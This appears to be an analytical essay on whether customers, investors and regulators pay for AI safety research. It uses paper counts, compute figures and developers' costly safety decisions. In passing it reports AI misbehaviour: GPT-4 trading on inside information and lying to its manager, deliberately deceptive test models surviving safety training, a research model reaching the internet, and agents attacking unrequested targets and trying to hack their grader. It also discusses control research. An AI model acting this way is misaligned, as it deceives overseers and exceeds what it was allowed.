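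The provider may invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates. If better safety training is worth a total of $10 million to its clients and the provider can collect half of that in higher fees, it will spend at most $5 million. The clients would gain by jointly paying for more, but they negotiate separately. The problem is less serious when there are more clients, because one round of training benefits them all.

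In an extension with several providers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, so there is no race to the top. This result depends on clients finding it hard to switch providers.

These results are theoretical and don't show how much any real company spends. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It gives good reason to expect a market for visible product safety, but no reason to expect one for research on catastrophic risks.

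### What the companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at what developers had actually studied. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be misused on a large scale. They put each paper in one category and also considered whether the research would make products more useful:

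| Research area | Papers | Does it make the product more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Yes, models become much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, by helping to design better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Yes, customers can use models for riskier work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Somewhat, tests can show how to improve abilities |
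| Power-seeking | 3 | No, preventing it may limit what models can do |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes, models become more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely in the near term |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Very little |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Yes, as more AI agents work together |
| Controlling untrusted models | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |

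Among the areas with any papers, the three that most clearly improve products (human feedback, robustness and honesty) account for 44 of the 80 papers. Five areas with little or no product benefit account for eight in total. This is roughly what you would expect if customers were influencing the research.

But the pattern has exceptions. Interpretability has 19 papers despite having few obvious customers, and honesty has only three, even though businesses badly want models that don't make things up. Companies also have other reasons to fund safety research, since evaluations can help satisfy regulators and interpretability impresses the researchers a company wants to hire.

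Counting papers is also a crude measure of research, because a paper that took two people a month counts as much as one that took twenty people a year. Companies may also withhold their most commercially valuable work from rivals and their robustness work from attackers, so the count probably understates how much safety research serves the product.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from an AI model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, of which 383 came from the companies.

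Strauss and colleagues argue that companies study models in the laboratory but neglect what happens once people use them. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation and hallucination. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'.

The companies did proportionally more on some problems than on others. These counts divide the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions:

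| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 46% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 13% |

Companies wrote nearly half the papers on accuracy, which customers notice, and about an eighth of those on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This fits the theory, but the numbers are small. Even accuracy made up less than 2% of the companies' papers, and the keyword search will have missed some research.

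Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives, since a company that documents the harm its product does may help people sue it. They also blame a belief in existential risk, which directs attention to the model and away from its everyday uses. If they are right, some research on catastrophe exists because people at these companies believe the risk is real, and it may have displaced work that customers would have found more useful.

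### What the companies spend

Spending would be better evidence than papers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives some figures, including how the company divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI itself used about 12%.

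The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, so it can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling. It also doesn't separate catastrophic-risk research from work on making Claude more reliable. And because it measures compute, it leaves out salaries, which may matter more for some kinds of safety research. A count of safety staff would help if every company defined safety the same way.

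People have proposed much larger shares. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 article by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others that called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. Delaney and colleagues note that it had disbanded the team working on this by May 2024.

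These percentages are not directly comparable because they are shares of different things. Gan reports that at least 73% of one frontier developer's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If exactly 73% went to research and development, 6% of that would be 4.4% of the developer's total compute spending. Gan's calculations start from an assumed 5%.

Customers seem to have paid for most of Anthropic's research, at least in an accounting sense. Mowshowitz calculates from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. That suggests it has used up only about $10 billion of investors' money. But this doesn't show that customers wanted the safety research.

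Customers also compete with safety researchers for chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and the company says demand has historically exceeded supply. When sales grow, safety researchers may have a larger budget but still struggle to get compute, because the same chips could serve paying customers.

Gan examines what would happen if a regulator moved some compute from customers to safety research. In one scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally get during an 18-month period of rapid AI progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts. Customers in this scenario also give up these services because a regulator makes them, not because they chose a safer product.

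### Does the same research serve both purposes?

How much protection against catastrophe customers unintentionally pay for varies a lot between techniques.

**Learning from human feedback** is the most commercially successful kind of AI safety research. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made models far more useful. Without it, a model may continue a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. The method also makes models less likely to be offensive or explain how to commit a crime.

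Getting a model to do what people ask is a good start on preventing loss of control. But the method rewards answers that people approve of, and people can't always tell whether an answer is good. Delaney and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader, told to make money and obey the law. It traded on inside information and then gave its manager a false explanation for the trade. Someone who saw only the explanation might have rated it highly.

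Researchers have proposed ways to supervise models whose work is too difficult for people to judge. In one, called debate, two copies of a model criticize each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favor methods that become useful sooner. Commercial demand therefore funds methods that work while people can still check the answers, and much less of the research that would matter most with superhuman systems.

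**Interpretability** has a much weaker link to customers. In a 2024 study that Delaney and colleagues describe, researchers found where a medium-sized model represented concepts such as deception and unsafe code, and could change its behavior by strengthening or weakening them. If this method becomes reliable, it might reveal that a model is hiding its goals, which testing its answers could not do with certainty.

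Customers would hardly notice interpretability research. It might eventually help developers build better models or comply with rules requiring explainable AI decisions. But Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest its values and history may be the reason. OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell similar products to similar customers, so if demand were the main reason, they would presumably have published about as many.

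Commercial demand and public safety overlap more in research on **misuse filters**, which check what users ask or what the model answers and block harmful content. Research that makes these filters harder to get around protects the public as well as the reputation of a bank that uses the model.

The bank still has no reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, which require someone to decide which questions are dangerous, bring in experts, and check that the filter can withstand a determined attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Customers may have paid for much of the underlying technology, but the companies applied it to bioweapons because of their own tests for catastrophic misuse, not because customers complained.

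Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, even though such systems are common. Companies may do little research on them or keep it secret. Either way, other developers have less to copy. A filter on customers' requests also does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control before release.

Privacy law, more than customer demand, encouraged research on unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model. Researchers became interested in it partly because European law gives people a right to have their data erased. Others then adapted it to remove dangerous knowledge, which made it useful against catastrophe. In one experiment, a model's scores on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity fell almost to the level of guessing, with very little effect on its other abilities.

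Gan points out that legitimate safety research can also make models more capable, so dangerous abilities may arrive sooner. The research that customers most want to pay for is the most likely to have this effect, because they are paying for a better product.

### Research without an obvious customer

Delaney and colleagues identified three areas where companies had published little and seemed unlikely to gain much more incentive to do so.

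The first is building deliberately misaligned models, much as biologists study disease in mice. In one experiment, researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that standard safety training generally failed to make them stop. It helps to know this before a dangerous model develops the same behavior by itself. But such research could alarm the public, encourage regulation, and serve as evidence in court that a company knew about a danger. Anthropic researchers pioneered this work anyway, and the company's 2025 sales sheet presented research on deceptive AI as protection for businesses.

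The second is safety when several AI systems interact. Trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which the stock market briefly lost about a trillion dollars. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it. But businesses want their own agents to work well with others, and Google DeepMind has done relevant research that the count missed.

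The third is safety by design, the search for new kinds of AI that would be safer from the start. One approach aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below a set limit. This would take years and might produce less capable systems at first, so it has little to offer customers now. The British government has put £59 million into it, and such research probably needs public funding like this.

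*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. When the question's examples included problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted more research, but fewer wanted "much more". The paper concludes that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That is plausible, though the respondents may have considered bias less important.

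A lack of customers for safety research isn't always permanent. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. In one version, a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's code for hidden flaws. They expected companies to do more control research if outside researchers showed that it worked.

Developers now have a selfish reason to care about control, because they use AI agents for their own research. Anthropic's September 2026 figures include a measure of how well it can oversee agents on its own systems and intervene in what they do. An agent that secretly sabotaged that research would hurt Anthropic before anyone else. Businesses that let agents write their software face a similar risk, so both they and developers have a reason to pay for control, at least against the kinds of sabotage they expect.

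## What developers do when safety costs them revenue

A developer that funds research on controlling its own AI agents is partly protecting itself, so the expense isn't much of a sacrifice. Its priorities are easier to see when the careful choice costs it money.

### The price of delay

Anthropic said in its prospectus that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Total revenue that quarter was $16.956 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so recent models earned more than $13.5 billion, or about $1 billion a week.

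Holding a model back would cost much less than this, because most customers would keep using the old one. If a new model arrived six weeks late and customers spent a fifth less in the meantime (an invented figure), Anthropic would lose about $1.5 billion at the third quarter's rate. A hundred extra safety researchers at $1 million each (also invented) would cost $100 million a year. So a company can afford a lot of safety research and still be reluctant to delay a release until the results are in.

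Competition makes it financially riskier to delay a new model, because customers who leave for a better one may not come back and old models are hard to sell at their original prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that contract discounts and lower prices on new versions reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

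Developers nevertheless made several choices in 2026 that cost them time, customers or abilities:

| When | Developer | What it gave up | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Military work without limits on use | Federal agencies as customers |
| April to June | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos Preview | About two months of general sales |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
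| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and testing its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | Moonshot | Cyberattack material in training data | 9.5 points on a hacking test |
| November to January | Anthropic | Starting to train its next model | At least six weeks |

### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public but gave forty companies access. Some of them may have paid, so Anthropic didn't necessarily lose all revenue from the model. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, an unauthorized group also used a contractor's access at an outside vendor to reach the model on the day of the announcement.

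Worry about cyberattacks can explain the restriction, and so can fear of being blamed if one happened. Customer pressure can't explain it, because customers had wanted the model and Daniela Amodei found it uncomfortable to refuse them.

The second delay came at an earlier stage of a model's development. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it needs to. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026),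 Roger Dearnaley says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models' abilities to safety work.

A six-week delay is a real concession if, as Amodei says, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it may cost less than it seems. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, along with $2 billion in charges for matching donations. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers, so postponing a training run might save money at first. Investors weren't alarmed, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

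Anthropic may also have been preparing for extra safety requirements under its own framework. On November 2 it warned investors that it might "imminently meet" the framework's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Rijo explains that meeting it would trigger those requirements.

Outsiders also have to take the six weeks on trust, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training.

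### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal of some military uses is better evidence, because the government publicly punished the company for it. Nolan reports that Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by announcing a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

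Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Many risks listed in prospectuses never materialize, and total sales show no sign of this one. Revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after Trump's order. Such fast growth could easily hide the loss of some military contractors, though. Comparing contractors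 with similar companies that do no government work would show whether the designation drove customers away.

The federal government, a customer, wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused and lost its business. The refusal was meant to protect people who might be watched or attacked, most of whom will never buy anything from Anthropic. Some private customers may have admired the decision, but the company could hardly have counted on them to make up for the lost federal business. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic acted from conviction, perhaps with some concern about how staff would react if it gave in. However, the refusal only limited what customers could do with existing models and didn't fund any research.

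### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to release.

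Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reported that an earlier pause, announced on August 18, stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

The two pauses delayed future products but didn't take any existing ones away from customers. If both delayed the next model by their full length, OpenAI lost about three and a half weeks. The actual delay was probably shorter, because the August pause covered only part of the work and researchers can do other things while training is stopped.

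OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause in September. A model that escapes its test environment can damage its developer's own systems, or attack someone else's and leave the developer with the blame. That had already happened in the Hugging Face incident. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets they hadn't been asked to attack and trying to hack the system that graded their work. An airline that grounds its planes after a near miss protects its passengers and also avoids the cost of a crash. OpenAI's pause, which took an accident to bring about, similarly protected the company as well as others.

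### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, after removing cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

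The method suits a company that releases its model weights publicly. Moonshot did so on November 4, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove filters or run the model where Moonshot can't see it. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder, although a determined attacker could train it further.

The choice doesn't seem to have hurt the model's standing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the model led open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index on December 3. Most people who use a model for writing or ordinary programming wouldn't notice a lower hacking score. Security teams might, since finding flaws in their own systems takes many of the same skills. Moonshot may have acted out of concern for potential victims or to avoid trouble with governments, and the test scores can't show which.

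### Promises that became expensive

Developers have also backed away from costly promises. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a now-disbanded team that worked on aligning superintelligent AI. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited unnamed sources who said the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote when he resigned that it had been struggling for computing power.

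Even as written, the pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total supply hypothetically grew fivefold, the promised 20% would be only 4% of the new total. OpenAI also never published a schedule that outsiders could have used to check whether it was falling behind.

Anthropic's retreat concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more dangerous faster than the company could add safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, another critical blog post, points out that the policy implied this pause without promising it. Employees apparently took it as a promise anyway. The post quotes a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past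 the sirens.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. It argued that the world might be no safer if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. At that time, it could still hope that other developers or governments would adopt similar limits before its policy required it to stop. By 2026 the race to the top had led several developers to publish frameworks, but Anthropic didn't trust them to stop if it did.

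Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, because safety was no longer in its interest, and that it wanted to show it was open for business. She also thought the company's policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms such as chatbot errors and fraud.

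Khlaaf may be right that commercial pressure lay behind the revision, but Anthropic was still using safety as marketing five months later, when it ran a television advertisement about the dangers of AI. A simpler explanation is that the brand was still useful and the commitment had become too expensive. In the same month as the revision, Anthropic accepted the loss of federal customers to keep its limits on military use. Those limits lost it one group of customers, whereas a long pause in training would have put its whole business at risk.

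### What Anthropic will do alone

Amodei's two essays on "pacing the frontier" separate the steps Anthropic is willing to take alone from those it isn't. In September he proposed three:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

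Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because rivals that agree to slow down could break antitrust law.

The November essay outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. Pacing would block a developer from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

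Under the speed limit Amodei wants, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 14-day and 60-day waits using a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and the 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on the forecasting model, but both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

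Other critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He expects a slowdown that long to require an international agreement, because the United States isn't that far ahead of China.

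A company might refuse to wait alone but ask for a law that makes everyone wait. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a month's delay costs a developer $2 billion if its rival carries on, mostly in lost customers. If both wait, customers have no better product to switch to, and each company loses only $300 million. If each company's leaders value the extra safety at $500 million, neither company will wait alone, but both would be better off under a rule that applied to them equally.

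This is a problem for the idea that competition is enough. A race to the top works well when rivals can match a practice cheaply or benefit from matching it. If one developer delays for a long time, its rivals have a reason to use that time to overtake it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic backed a pause in AI development only if several well-funded developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would embed evaluators but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. He also noted Anthropic's view that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI.

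The six-week delay is a partial exception, since Anthropic took that step without waiting for anyone else. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days after each new frontier model, and Anthropic has promised only one such delay, of six weeks.

In a June report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI also said that democratic governments, rather than companies alone, must ultimately decide the rules. But in November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers could individually commit not to cross shared limits on ability until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One measure of ability would be pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant.

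Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief science officer responded within weeks by publishing Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This was a quick race to the top, but the companies gave up little by sharing these records. A limit on pretraining loss would be harder to agree on. The measure also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a company could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable.

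### Who employs the inspector?

Anthropic has already started the part of the plan that uses embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

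Dave Karpf had already objected to the idea in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei is probably sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic by requiring rivals to adopt practices it already has. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and that banks face heavy fines.

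Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the people working beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its fraud came to light.

Gyges (2026), whom Karpf cites, makes the case against METR in particular in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

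The first assessment gives both sides some support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and state where they depended on the removed evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the speedup. The assessment gave the public an estimate it would otherwise have had to get from Anthropic, but METR had no power to make the company slow down.

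### Customers, governments, staff and conviction

There is no sign that customers asked for any of these sacrifices, though they might later reward a company for having been careful. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, businesses wanted Mythos sooner, and OpenAI's pauses affected models that nobody could buy yet.

Governments matter more, though mostly through rules that don't exist yet. The government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos 5 in June, but no comparable order prompted the choices in the table. A developer that expects regulation has good reason to adopt the rules early and help write them. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a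 minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Outside criticism may have influenced him. Evaluators also have some government backing, because developers including Anthropic signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Pressure from staff is harder to measure because most of it happens in private. The Anthropic employees who thought the scaling policy bound the company presumably cared whether it did, but the company still loosened it. At OpenAI, the alignment team couldn't get the computing power that the company had publicly promised, and Leike complained about this as he left. Staff may have prevented other retreats from safety commitments that never became public.

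The remaining explanation is conviction, which fits the Pentagon dispute best and probably contributed to the delays. Anthropic's founders are unusually well placed to act on it. According to the prospectus, a company they own holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, so other shareholders can't outvote them on those. A trust with no financial stake chooses most of the board, although Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders can therefore accept a loss that many other chief executives would struggle to defend. They can also cut a delay short or rewrite the safety framework again.

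## Whether investors, insurers and job candidates pay for catastrophic-risk research

Founders who are free to spend on safety still need capital, insurance and staff, so investors, insurers and job candidates could insist on catastrophic-risk research that customers don't ask for. Investors have the most obvious reason to do so, since a catastrophe could make their shares worthless.

### What a smaller risk is worth to shareholders

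Suppose that research lowers the chance of a developer causing a catastrophe by Δp. The developer's shareholders save at most:

Δp × E

E is the value of the company. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Everyone together, including the shareholders, saves:

Δp × D

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. As an illustration, suppose a catastrophe would cause $50 trillion in total damage, which is about five months of the world's economic output. Research that lowered the probability of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth up to $1.75 billion to shareholders and $50 billion to everybody.

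Even the smaller figure is enough to pay a hundred researchers $1 million a year each for more than 17 years. Selfish shareholders should therefore want some catastrophic-risk research, but less than would be best for society. If cutting the risk by another 0.1 percentage points cost $10 billion, shareholders would lose $8.25 billion by paying for it, while society would gain $40 billion.

Shareholders also bear a smaller share of the losses as disasters get worse. If a disaster destroys the company, they bear up to 35% of the losses when the total is $5 trillion, but only 3.5% when it is $50 trillion. Their incentive to prevent a disaster is therefore weakest, relative to the damage, for the disasters that catastrophic-risk research mainly addresses.

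### When a rival causes the disaster

A careful developer can also lose money because of someone else's mistake. Suppose Anthropic is one of five developers that each have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and it finds a technique that halves the risk for any company using it. If Anthropic keeps the technique to itself, the total risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. If it publishes the technique and all its rivals adopt it, the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $250 billion to society.

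What publication is worth to Anthropic's shareholders depends on how a rival's disaster would affect their company (all the percentages are invented):

| Effect of a rival's disaster on Anthropic's value | Value of keeping the technique private | Value of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half, because governments restrict all developers | $1.75 billion | $5.25 billion |
| No change | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion |
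| Rises by a fifth, because customers switch to Anthropic | $1.75 billion | $0.35 billion |

Ho and colleagues found that rival airlines' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters. A large AI disaster would probably hurt every developer, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares the likely damage to the industry's reputation with that from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Shareholders therefore have a selfish reason to want their company to share research on the worst risks, though they would prefer a rival to pay for it.

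### Investors who own the whole market

Pension funds and index funds own a little of almost every listed company. A catastrophe would damage most of these companies at once, so such a fund could lose far more than its stake in the developer responsible. Suppose that $15 trillion of the $50 trillion in damage falls on listed companies:

| Whose losses count | Loss in the disaster | Value of a 0.1-point cut in risk |
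|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shareholders | $1.75 trillion | $1.75 billion |
| Owners of all listed companies | $15 trillion | $15 billion |
| Everyone | $50 trillion | $50 billion |

Diversified investors also gain little from a race between developers. If Anthropic takes a customer from Google, someone who owns shares in both is no better off. Most of what a developer loses by delaying a model goes to rivals whose shares these investors also own.

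But these investors also own the chipmakers and cloud companies that profit when developers hurry. If all listed companies are worth about $150 trillion, $15 billion is only 0.01% of that. A research program costing $1 billion easily passes the test. A pause that lowered share prices by 0.02% would cost these investors $30 billion, so it would pass only if it reduced the risk by more than 0.2 points. The argument therefore supports larger research budgets more strongly than long delays.

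New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, oversees pension funds worth $330 billion, according to JRJ's *New York City Comptroller Levine Writes to Anthropic's CEO* (2026). In October the city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, according to a CNBC report summarized in Wallstreetcn's *New York City Comptroller Urges Anthropic to Pause IPO*. Anthropic's bankruptcy would barely affect the city's pensioners, whereas a disaster that reduced the value of all the funds' holdings by 10% would cost the funds $33 billion.

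Levine, the New York City Comptroller, seems to think about the wider market. In *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future*, his office points out that the funds invest at every level of the AI industry. It calls for a robust safety framework for the most powerful systems and mentions the threat of AI going rogue.

In October Levine asked Anthropic to pause its initial public offering (IPO) until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. But the financial warning that JRJ reports is one any shareholder might give, that a catastrophic accident could lower Anthropic's share price. That drop would be by far the smaller part of his funds' losses from such an accident.

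SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the bank Morgan Stanley to postpone Anthropic's IPO and urged prospective investors to be cautious. The day before trading began, officials from five Democratic-led states were pressing Anthropic to explain how its warnings of catastrophe fitted with its plans to sell shares, according to East Money's *Anthropic Questioned Before Its Listing* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with the IPO on schedule.

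Safety may not have been the critics' only concern. Al Bayan's *New York Comptroller Warns of Weaker Shareholder Rights in Anthropic Offering* (2026) reports that Levine's renewed warning in November was partly about weak shareholder rights. In May, he and two other large pension investors had objected to the power SpaceX's IPO would give its management, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). Pension funds complain about founders' control at many kinds of companies. Levine is also an elected politician, and criticizing a large AI company may have appealed to voters.

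### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of other technology companies have voted on AI risks directly. All these proposals failed:

| Company | Date of vote | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple | February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 37% |
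| Meta | May 2024 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | June 2024 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | About 18% |

The totals for Meta and Alphabet understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders of both companies control most of the votes. But the proposals were only for reports, which cost almost nothing, and none was about loss of control or biological weapons. Shareholders who reject a report on misinformation seem unlikely to demand billions for catastrophic-risk research. These votes are more than two years old, however, and newer models might have changed some investors' minds.

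### Selling shares in a company that warns of catastrophe

About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus are about risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Most of these pages cover ordinary business problems, but Anthropic also told investors that people inside and outside the company worry that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete".

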